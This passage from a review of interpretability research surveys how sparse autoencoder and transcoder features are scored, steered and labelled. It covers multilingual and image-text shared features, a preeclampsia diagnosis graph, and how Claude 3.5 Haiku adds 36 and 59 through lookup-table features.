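Activations are a worse guide to how a feature affects one particular answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features from four models and recorded whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell. Predictions based on how a feature's activity varies with the answer's probability across prompts gave the right direction in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Predictions from gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to small changes,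 were right in 91 to 97 per cent. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues also prove that more observations would not solve this problem. Observed activations show only how the model's output changes along the directions in which activations naturally vary. If an intervention moves the activations in another direction, models that behave identically on every observed prompt can respond in opposite ways. The missing information has to come from gradients or interventions. This is a good reason to include an intervention in any definition of an output feature, as Arad and colleagues do, but it doesn't support their particular formula over others.

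### One prompt and one large push

Arad and colleagues measure the output score on a single prompt. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied how much a feature's effect depends on context. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, using contexts where the feature was highly active, contexts where it was inactive, and random contexts, and checked whether the logits moved in the same direction each time. Some features were more consistent than others. Simple statistics, such as how crowded the decoder vectors around a feature are, helped predict this consistency, but the best predictor varied by model. One neutral prompt can give a fairly good measure of a consistent feature's effect, but an inconsistent feature may get a low output score only because the test used the wrong prompt.

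The size of the steering change also matters. Guo and colleagues compared the actual effects of steering with the effects that gradients predict. The two agreed closely for small changes, and nearly always agreed in sign when the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. The output score's factor of 10 multiplies the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, so the two scales don't match exactly. But the change is still very large, and a feature's effect under it may not show what the feature does at its normal activation in an attribution graph.

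Using the same push for every feature also ignores that some features need a larger push than others to change the output. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features related to refusing harmful requests. After applying a filter modelled on the output score, they measured the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, this ranged from 2 to 10 units, and 12 of the 100 features didn't reach the target even at 20 units. In layer 36 of Gemma-2 9B, 46 of 100 failed to reach it. Features whose decoder vectors had many close neighbours tended to need a smaller push, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55, although this pattern disappeared in the deepest layer tested in the smaller model. Khan and colleagues explain the correlation by noting that pushing along one decoder vector partly activates its neighbours.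 If so, some of a feature's output score may come from its neighbours.

SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and a standard ranking may pick only some of them. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) replaced part of a top-ranked set with similar features from further down the ranking. Steering success rose in every comparison, by between almost zero and 4.5 percentage points. Scoring features one at a time can therefore miss an effect that several features share.

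Changing the steering strength can even change the kind of effect a feature has. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined features that seemed, judging by the texts that activated them most, to represent a chatbot's disclaimer that it is an AI. When they steered with these features, Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma-2 2B began to write as "we". The disclaimer label described when the features were active, but not what they caused across the range of steering strengths. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), even value-like features, which stand for facts such as a city's country, can shift the output in several directions at once.

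### Describing features by what they promote

A score between 0 and 1 shows how well a feature fits a type, but not what the feature means. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write descriptions of features from three kinds of evidence. One description used the texts that activate the feature most, which is the usual method. Another used the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises and lowers most. The third used the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts. This last method also captures effects that run through later layers.

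Each feature description was tested against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the model containing the feature generated one set of texts with that feature amplified, and one set for each of two random features amplified in the same way. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

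Descriptions based on activating texts did best on the input test, while those based on effects on the output did better on the output test. For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma-2 2B, the output test was passed by 49.2 per cent of descriptions from activating texts, 56.5 per cent of those from the direct logit effect and 54.9 per cent of those from amplification. For neurons in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the pass rates on the input test were 85.6 per cent for activating texts, 71.2 per cent for the direct logit effect and 74 per cent for amplification. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

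Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two sides by hand for 100 SAE features, using descriptions from activating texts and from the direct logit effect. The relations between them were as follows:

- In 41 per cent of cases, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23 per cent, they covered different aspects that made sense together. In an example from elsewhere in the paper, a feature is active on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".
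- In another 23 per cent, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept in the activating texts.
- In 13 per cent, the two had no clear relation.

These figures cover only descriptions that passed both tests, so they leave out the features that are hardest to describe. Even so, a description of only one side would have been incomplete for more than half of the features.

A feature's effect on the output can also help reveal what activates it. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from the tokens that each promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those from MLP outputs. In most successful cases, a prompt with a single ordinary token was enough. This suggests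 that residual-stream features often respond to the same tokens that they affect, which is the overlap that the input score measures. The much lower figure for MLP outputs is consistent with this overlap depending on where in the model the SAE is placed.

Such descriptions can contain only what tokens in the model's vocabulary can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work badly for features that track position, for example, because no set of tokens means "near the start of the sentence".

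### Reading descriptions from weights and circuits

All of the methods so far need either a large collection of texts or experiments on the running model. Transcoders offer another source of evidence, because the connection between two features within one token position has a part that is the same for every prompt. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these fixed weights to describe features in a method called WeightLens. It has three steps:

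1. Compare the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token, and its decoder vector with every unembedding vector. Keep the tokens with exceptionally high values.
2. Find the earlier features whose decoder vectors match this feature's encoder vector unusually well, and add the tokens from their descriptions as candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.

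The last step is necessary because many strong weights have no effect in practice. It also limits the method to features that are active on certain tokens whatever the context. WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8 per cent of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2 1B. On most measures, these descriptions did about as well as, or better than, descriptions based on activating texts. They did worse on how exclusively a feature responds to the concept described, which suggests that many of the features also depend on context. No similar check exists for the tokens that a feature promotes, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat that part of the description as optional.

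A second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It calculates which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through attention, and which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature influenced. It then hides the rest of the text before a language model writes the description. For example, one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B is active on a confusing mix of words. The earlier tokens that contribute to its activation show that each of these words refers to something already mentioned or marked as definite by a word such as "the", "this" or "former".

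Feature 91 in layer 21 is active on certain verbs and the word "on". It mainly causes the model to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several tokens later. The direct logit effect and the output score cover only the next token, so they can't show a phrase that builds up over several steps.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found that steering a single transcoder feature rarely had a large effect on the model's output, whichever method had produced the description. They attribute this to redundancy in the model and to the difference between what the features represent: a transcoder feature represents only part of what one MLP adds, whereas a residual-stream SAE feature represents part of the whole stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar gap between SAEs of MLP outputs and SAEs of the residual stream. Most transcoder features in an attribution graph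 might therefore get low output scores even if their direct logit effects are clear, so steering a whole supernode would be a fairer test.

### What low scores leave open

The input score also requires a feature to promote the tokens that activate it. A feature that is active on "apologize" and promotes "for" therefore scores zero, although a person labelling by hand would call it an input feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that such features are common in layer 21 of Gemma-2 2B.

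This affects how to read the layer profile. Arad and colleagues found input scores near zero in the last third of the layers. In the transcoders for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, by contrast, features that respond to fixed tokens become rarer in the middle layers and then more common again, though not as common as in early layers. The two studies used different kinds of dictionary, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the drop in input scores comes from this extra requirement. But the drop can't be taken as evidence that late features have stopped following particular tokens. Researchers could find out by measuring separately, on the same dictionary, whether features follow particular tokens and whether they promote them.

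Low scores on both measures are even harder to interpret. It is tempting to call such features abstract, especially as they are most common in the middle layers, but several other kinds of feature would score the same:

- A feature that is active on one word and promotes a wide range of words that tend to follow it.
- A feature that mainly suppresses tokens, since both scores use only the tokens that a feature promotes.
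- A feature that acts on the output through later features, and so has no meaningful list of tokens of its own.
- A polysemantic feature. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the activating texts of each feature by the circuits behind them, they found an average of 4.5 groups per feature in layer 7 of Gemma-2 2B, compared with 1.05 in layer 0.

A feature can depend on context without being abstract. Most features in layer 12 of the same model depend heavily on context, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe them as encoding very specific patterns. Activity on different words with the same meaning would be better evidence of abstraction. Rule-based methods check for this by comparing a feature's activity across prompts written for the purpose.

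## Abstract features in the middle layers

Researchers can test whether a feature is abstract by expressing the same meaning in different words, another language or another medium, such as a picture. If the feature stays active, it probably represents the meaning. They can then change the feature's activation and check whether the output changes as expected for that meaning. Translations suit both tests well because an English sentence and its Chinese translation share hardly any tokens.

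### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. Each version asks for the opposite of "small" and stops at an opening quotation mark, so the answer should come next. The three attribution graphs are very similar, and Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation in each of them into three parts:

- The operand is "small". Early features on this token represent its meaning as a size.
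- The operation is finding an antonym. On the last token, features in the middle layers become active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective.
- The output language comes from features in the first few layers on the last token. They detect cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text or the beginning of a Chinese document.

The size and antonym features lead to features for "large" that are active in all three languages. The language features then help activate an output feature for the right word, such as "large" in Chinese.

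The groups that Lindsey and colleagues describe as multilingual contain 27 features, and 20 of them are active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remain in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in every language but have much less influence on the answer in one of them.

The graphs also leave out an important step. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing the attention patterns, which the graphs hold fixed, so the interventions carry more weight here than the edges do. Lindsey and colleagues changed each of the three parts separately:

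| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features added | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features | Synonym features from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size features on "small", "petit" or "小" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
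| Output language | Features that detect the prompt's language | The equivalent features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two results are the strongest evidence of abstraction, because the added features came from English prompts but produced correct answers in French and Chinese. The later layers must use these features in much the same way in all three languages. When the researchers changed the operation, the features for "large" weakened and the features earlier in the graph stayed the same, as the graph predicts.

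The synonym features needed six times their usual activation, far outside their normal range. The answer changed at about four times the usual activation in every language, so English didn't need noticeably less than the others. The need for such high activation suggests that the chosen features are only part of the mechanism.

The size features work across languages but are in early layers, so such features aren't confined to the middle of the model. Many other features on the same token seem to respond only to the word "small" itself. Lindsey and colleagues chose the features with the most influence on the answer.

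### How many features translations share

Three short prompts can't show how common such features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For two versions with sets of active features A and B, the overlap in a given layer is

overlap = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B or both)

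In a made-up example, an English paragraph activates 100 features in one layer and its French translation activates 80, with 60 features active in both. Together they activate 120 different features, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Some features are active on almost any text, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared between languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet, so shared spelling can't explain much of the overlap for these pairs.

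The measure is fairly crude. It ignores how active a feature is and where in the paragraph it is active, and names or numbers that stay the same in translation could raise the result. Each model also needs its own dictionary, which could account for some of the difference between the two models.

### Training models on different mixes of languages

Most text used to train large models is in English, which makes it hard to know whether shared features depend on a dominant language. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20 per cent of the training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. For each mix, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters and a 4-layer model with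 about 69 million. They then trained CLTs on activations sampled evenly across the languages, so that the features wouldn't favour the language with the most training text.

Each feature received a score for how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. If A_l is the number of short text sequences in language l that activate the feature, then

p_l = A_l / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_5)

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_5 log p_5)

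Harrasse and colleagues rescale H, the entropy of the distribution, to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in German scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in French and German but inactive in the other three languages scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. To get a figure for a whole layer, the researchers weight each feature by how often it is active.

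In the 12-layer models, this figure is fairly low in the early layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again towards the output. The curve has this shape for all four mixes. It also has this shape, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, in another model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Shared features therefore don't require English, or any other dominant language, in the training text.

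The 4-layer models don't show the pattern, and all their layers have similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a minimum size. But the 4-layer models also learned from a different kind of text, a set of simple stories translated into all five languages, so size may not be the only reason.

A high score doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. A polysemantic feature that is active on one French word and an unrelated Arabic word would also score 0.43 if both words were equally common. Harrasse and colleagues saw this problem in the earliest layers, where some features that respond mostly to one token also respond to unrelated ones. They reduced it by calculating the score from only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly.

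Their attribution graphs provide a separate check, and the result depends on the kind of word the model has to predict. On a prompt such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", groups of middle-layer features with high scores appear in all five languages. On "It was a piece", where the next word is a preposition, most features in the graph belong to one language. This makes sense, since a preposition depends more on a particular language's grammar than the word "seasons" does.

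Even when a model has shared features, a prompt may fail to activate them. Harrasse and colleagues asked models for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90 per cent English text, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features about men and women found in most of the other languages, and the model answered wrongly. The group appeared in Arabic when the share of English was 50 per cent. When the researchers added the missing features and weakened others that seemed to copy "men" from the prompt, the model answered correctly in Arabic. They searched a wide range of strengths for ones that worked, so the result shows that the shared features can produce the answer, but not that they would at normal strength.

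The difficulty may come partly from how the tokenizer splits Arabic words. It averages 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, although the researchers built it from equal amounts of text in each language. Many of the Arabic fragments have no meaning of their own, and the first few layers have to reassemble them into words. Harrasse and colleagues found weaker connections from these fragments to the features needed for the answer.

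### How late features set the output language

After the shared middle layers, the model still has to produce a word in one particular language. In the models of Harrasse and colleagues, this depends mainly on a small number of late features that are active on a large share of the tokens in their language, in some cases 50 to 100 per cent. The tokens on which they are inactive are mostly at the beginning of a sequence, where the language may still be unclear, especially between English, French and German.

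To test these features, the researchers set those for the original language to zero and added those for another language, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens, but it usually reached first place only when the researchers also changed other features or searched for the right intervention strength. The late features therefore influence the language of the answer but don't determine it alone.

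In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the language by replacing features in the first few layers. This is consistent with the result in the smaller models, because the late features there get their input from early features and token embeddings. A feature such as "this text is in French" can therefore be active in both early and late layers. It is specific to one language, but it is not an input feature in the usual sense, since no short list of tokens describes when it is active.

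Harrasse and colleagues also report that between 77 and 89 per cent of the features specific to one language are also specific to another. These figures don't fit their definition, which requires at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature to be in that language. A feature could meet this requirement for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, which should be rare.

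### Adding and removing "not"

The experiments so far mostly changed groups of features. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested whether a single feature can have the same effect in several languages. They chose negation because its form varies widely between languages. English uses "not", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb, and Chinese uses "不".

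Researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a negation, and looked for SAE features that are more active on the negative sentence. They used English sentences to select one feature in each of three models, then strengthened or weakened it while the model translated sentences from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A change counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost a negation, was in the right language, wasn't repetitive and otherwise kept its content.

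In Gemma 3 4B, the selected feature added a negation in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and removed one in 91 to 96 per cent, depending on the language. It also succeeded in 87 to 99 per cent of cases in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers hadn't used to find it. The feature in Llama 3.1 8B was less reliable in Vietnamese, where it removed only 57 per cent of negations. It was also active less often on negated Vietnamese sentences, which may explain the weaker effect.

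The feature in Gemma is hard to classify. It is in layer 4 of 34 and is strongly active on negation words, so it could count as an input feature for a category of closely related tokens. But these tokens are related by their meaning, and in eight languages the feature has the effect expected from that meaning. It meets both tests of abstraction, although in any one language it looks like an ordinary input feature.

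Such clear results may be unusual. *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, another 2026 study, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that most SAE features don't have the same causal effect across languages, even when they are active in several of them. Overlap counts like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku measure only activity, so they probably include many features that would fail an intervention test.

### Features shared by images and text

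A picture of Mars and the word "Mars" have even less in common on the surface than two translations of the same word. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues looked for features that respond to both. They studied a version of Gemma 3 4B that accepts images. A separate vision network turns each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes along with the text tokens. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers on a mixture of text and images, so one feature can be active on words, on parts of an image or on both.

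Features that combine what something looks like with what it means appear only from about layer 20. Most earlier features respond to only images or only text. Some features for simple content are exceptions. In a graph for a sum shown as a picture, a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 was already active in the lower layers.

In the graph for a picture of Mars, a visual feature for planets in general leads to more specific features, and then to one that represents both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This last feature influences the answer most. In an intervention, Yang and colleagues used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated visual features for Earth, which they had found with another picture. The later features and the model's answer changed to ones about Earth.

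Other features group things by appearance rather than by meaning. A picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike. Another feature in the same graph was active on pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which have little in common except the word "sea" in their names. So activity across two media is not enough to show that a feature represents a general concept.

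This evidence is weaker than the multilingual evidence. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and judged the results of their interventions by eye. They had also replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, so the original model might respond differently. To make features easier to label, they added small sets of pictures related to the image under study, such as 30 pictures of sea otters, but this could make a broad feature for furry animals look like one for sea otters.

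### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't mention

A feature can also represent a meaning that no word or picture in the prompt expresses directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

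Several features related to preeclampsia are active, although the word isn't in the prompt. Some respond most strongly to the word itself in ordinary text, some to discussions of its symptoms, and others to any text about the condition. The first kind is active here without the word, although a researcher might label it an input feature for that word based on its top activating texts. Like the Texas features in the graph for Dallas, these features represent a step that the prompt leaves out.

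In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes the most by far, followed by blood pressure, while the other symptoms add little. The preeclampsia features activate features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. The graph also contains weaker features for alternative diagnoses, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

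When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This is good evidence that the suppressed features represent the diagnosis, because the model switched to a symptom of the main alternative diagnosis rather than to an unrelated word.

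This case has textbook symptoms, however, and other cases were less clear. For a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the listed symptoms, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received only weak input from them but still helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

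### Whether shared features favour English

Even features that are active in every language may affect output more strongly in some languages than in others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Other languages depend more on separate output features, each specific to a word in one language. The English quotation-mark features also work differently from those for other languages. They mostly suppress features that would promote the answer in another language and inhibit the English one, rather than promoting English words directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer features are truly multilingual but that English is the default output.

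Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar default without relying on features. They took sentences that a model translates well in one pair of languages and badly in another. One layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one. They repeated this with a vector from a different sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, the effect can't depend on the content of the sentence.

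In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, vectors from translations into English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whichever sentence they came from. A vector from the right sentence improved the content more than one from the wrong sentence only from layer 17. The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came at about layer 24. The order was the same in two other models. Qian and Scherrer changed the vectors only at the last token, so their results show when information is available there, which may be later than when the model computes it.

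Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the switch to English with SAE features. The full vectors had put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but adding or removing between three and seven hand-checked features per layer had no effect. The dictionary reconstructed the residual stream well in this model, so poor reconstruction probably doesn't fully explain the failure. They point out that a different dictionary or choice of features might have worked. A model can evidently lean towards English without any feature that a researcher would label "English", so the absence of such features from an attribution graph is weak evidence that the model's middle layers are neutral between languages.

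### The effects of dictionaries and labels

The number of abstract features that researchers find also depends on the dictionary. If it contains separate features for the same concept in French and Chinese, the measured overlap between the languages will be too low, even if the model represents the concept the same way in both. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe the generalisation they find as a lower bound. But a dictionary with too few features may combine unrelated words from different languages, which makes the measured overlap too high.

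The texts used to train a dictionary also affect which features it learns, so a dictionary can miss an abstraction that is present in the model. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on multilingual text gave more reliable steering across languages. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar dependence with refusal features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has general "harmful request" features, which receive input from features for particular dangers such as hacking. The general features are active mostly in conversations between a user and the assistant, and dictionaries trained without such conversations contained very few refusal features.

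Finally, people assign labels such as "antonym". Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The successful swap supports the label, but it would also support narrower ones, such as "opposite of an adjective of size or temperature". The dot products between the encoder vectors of the antonym and synonym features are all positive, so these features tend to respond to similar contexts and aren't opposites inside the model, although their names might suggest it.

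The negation feature in Gemma is active on negation words, the one in Llama on other words in negated sentences, and the one in Qwen3.5 9B on both. All three add and remove "not", and a researcher could reasonably label each one "negation" even though they are active on different words. Nguyen and colleagues tested them only on sentences with an explicit negation word, so it is unclear whether they also respond to verbs such as "fail" and "lack", which express a similar meaning without one.

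## Features that carry out operations

Function features, one of the five coarse types in *Circuit Tracing*, are best described by the operation they carry out. The clearest examples come from arithmetic. An "add 9" feature helps to produce 95 when the other number is 86 and 50 when it is 41. Only the operation stays the same, so the label describes the operation rather than a word in the prompt or the answer.

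### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered "95". Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token, so the model has to produce both digits at once. It can't write the ones digit first and then carry, as people do on paper.

For each feature active on the "=" token, the researchers drew an operand plot. This is a grid with one square for every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, coloured by how active the feature is on that problem. Within this set of problems, the plot fully describes which inputs the feature responds to. A second plot shows how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each number as an answer. For features on the two operands, a third plot shows how strongly each number's embedding excites the feature.

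The operand plots have a few recurring shapes, which correspond to different computational roles:

| Role | When the feature is active | Shape of the operand plot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-function | One of the two numbers meets a condition | Horizontal or vertical stripes | "add _9" |
| Lookup-table | The first number meets one condition and the second meets another | Points or patches, often repeated in a grid | "_6 + _9" |
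| Sum | The sum meets a condition | Diagonal stripes | "sum = _5" |
| Mostly active | On most addition problems | Mostly filled | |
| Miscellaneous | In odd patterns, often mixtures of the other roles | Irregular | |

In these labels, an underscore stands for any preceding digits, so "_6" covers 6, 16, 26 and so on. A tilde means "roughly", so "~30" covers numbers near 30. The miscellaneous features have less influence on the answer than the others.

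The taxonomy also has a second axis, the kind of condition that activates the feature. Conditions vary in three ways:

- **Precision.** A condition may require an exact digit or number, an exact range of 2 or 10 numbers, or a fuzzy range between 2 and 50 numbers wide.
- **Modularity.** Some conditions concern a number's actual size, and others only its remainder after division. "Ends in 5" means a remainder of 5 after division by 10. Division by 10 and 100 is common, and division by 2, 5, 25 or 50 less so.
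- **Digit pattern.** A few conditions concern how a number is written, such as "starts with 51". These features have little influence on the answers to addition problems.

A feature's role and its condition can vary separately. For example, "sum = _5" and "sum ~92" have the same role but very different precision. Ameisen and colleagues assigned all these labels by hand, and without the operand plots they had trouble distinguishing fuzzy ranges of different widths.

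Even a complete operand plot doesn't fully justify the word "add" in a feature's label. The stripes for "add _9" show that the feature is active whenever one of the numbers ends in 9, but a feature that only recorded the digit would produce the same stripes. The evidence that the "add _9" feature carries out an operation comes from its connections to lookup-table features, which combine the 9 with the last digit of the other number.

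### From the operands to 95

Input features on the tokens "36" and "59" represent each number's last digit, approximate size and value. Attention carries this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens.

One path computes the last digit of the sum. The "_9" feature on "59" activates "add _9" at the "=" token. Together, "add _9" and the "_6" feature from the other number activate the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9", which activates "sum = _5".

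Two other paths estimate the size of the answer. The less precise one starts from "~30" and "~59" and runs through a lookup-table feature for a number near 40 plus a number near 50. The more precise one runs through "add ~57" and a lookup-table feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60. These paths lead to "sum ~92".

The two results together activate "sum = _95", which promotes the answer. Alone, "sum = _5" would fit any number ending in 5, and "sum ~92" would fit a range of neighbouring numbers. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, the answer has to be 95. The simplified graph contains no separate step for carrying the one.

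Many features along these paths also affect the answer directly. "_6 + _9" raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, and the imprecise features raise the logits of numbers in the right range. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the model's method as several heuristics that reinforce one another. This agrees with earlier work on neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, who called the method a "bag of heuristics".

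### Why addition needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for a "sum = 5" feature to read the two numbers directly. A short proof shows why one feature can't do this. Suppose that each number makes its own contribution to the feature's pre-activation, and that the contributions add up:

pre(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Here u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) that of the second, and c a constant. The feature is active when the total exceeds a threshold θ. A general "sum = 5" feature has to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Adding the pre-activations for these two problems gives

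pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c

The same terms can be regrouped into two other problems:

pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4)

If both values on the left exceed θ, their total exceeds 2θ. The total on the right is the same, so at least one value there must also exceed θ. The feature is therefore active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although these sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it holds for any threshold and any choice of u and v.

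Applying a threshold twice solves this problem. A lookup-table feature can require two conditions. In a made-up example, a first number ending in 6 contributes 0.6, a second number ending in 9 contributes 0.6, and the threshold is 1, so the feature needs both. This feature satisfies the constraint. If it is active on 36 + 59 and 46 + 69, it is also active on 36 + 69, which is correct because those numbers end in 6 and 9. A sum feature can then take input from many lookup-table features, such as "_6 + _9", "_8 + _7" and "_4 + _1", any of which can help activate it.

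Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup step to the architecture of both the model and the CLT. But the proof doesn't cover every model. Many language models use gated MLPs, which compute a neuron's activation by applying a nonlinear function to one sum like the one above and multiplying the result by a second such sum. A product can violate the constraint. For example, if s is the sum of the two numbers, (s − 4.5) × (5.5 − s) is positive for only one whole number, s = 5. A transcoder feature has no second factor, so it would need a lookup step to imitate such a neuron. In a model with gated MLPs, some lookup-table features could therefore come from the dictionary rather than the model.

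### Suppressing one digit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues steered each supernode negatively and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer. Suppressing "_6" weakened "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" but left "sum ~92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98.

The model answered 98 when the 6 was suppressed and 91 when "_9" was suppressed. In both cases the last digit changed and the first digit remained 9, as one would expect if separate paths determine them. The exact wrong digit may mean little, because negative steering pushes features outside their normal range, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such number patterns. For example, the 8 in 98 may come from adding the 9 to itself, while the size estimate keeps the answer in the nineties. But by the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should have left 6 + 6 and produced 92.

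The other interventions support the same division. Suppressing "~30" or "~59" weakened the imprecise lookup-table features and the size estimate, but not the last-digit path. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers, which makes sense if mainly the size estimate remained. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the prediction over a wider range.

These experiments concern one problem. To see whether the features work together in the same way on other problems, Ameisen and colleagues examined virtual weights, the part of the connection between two features that is the same for every prompt. Virtual weights can be misleading, because a large one has no effect if the two features are never active together. To make this less likely, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems.

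Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. "add _9" connects to "_6 + _9", "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9". "_6 + _9" connects to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, which probably become active when the size estimate matches those sums. The graph for 36 + 59 therefore seems to show part of a more general method. These connections are better evidence for the label "add _9" than any single graph, because they show the same feature combining with different other features.

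### Using addition to count months

A feature that carries out an operation should also be useful when the answer isn't a number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

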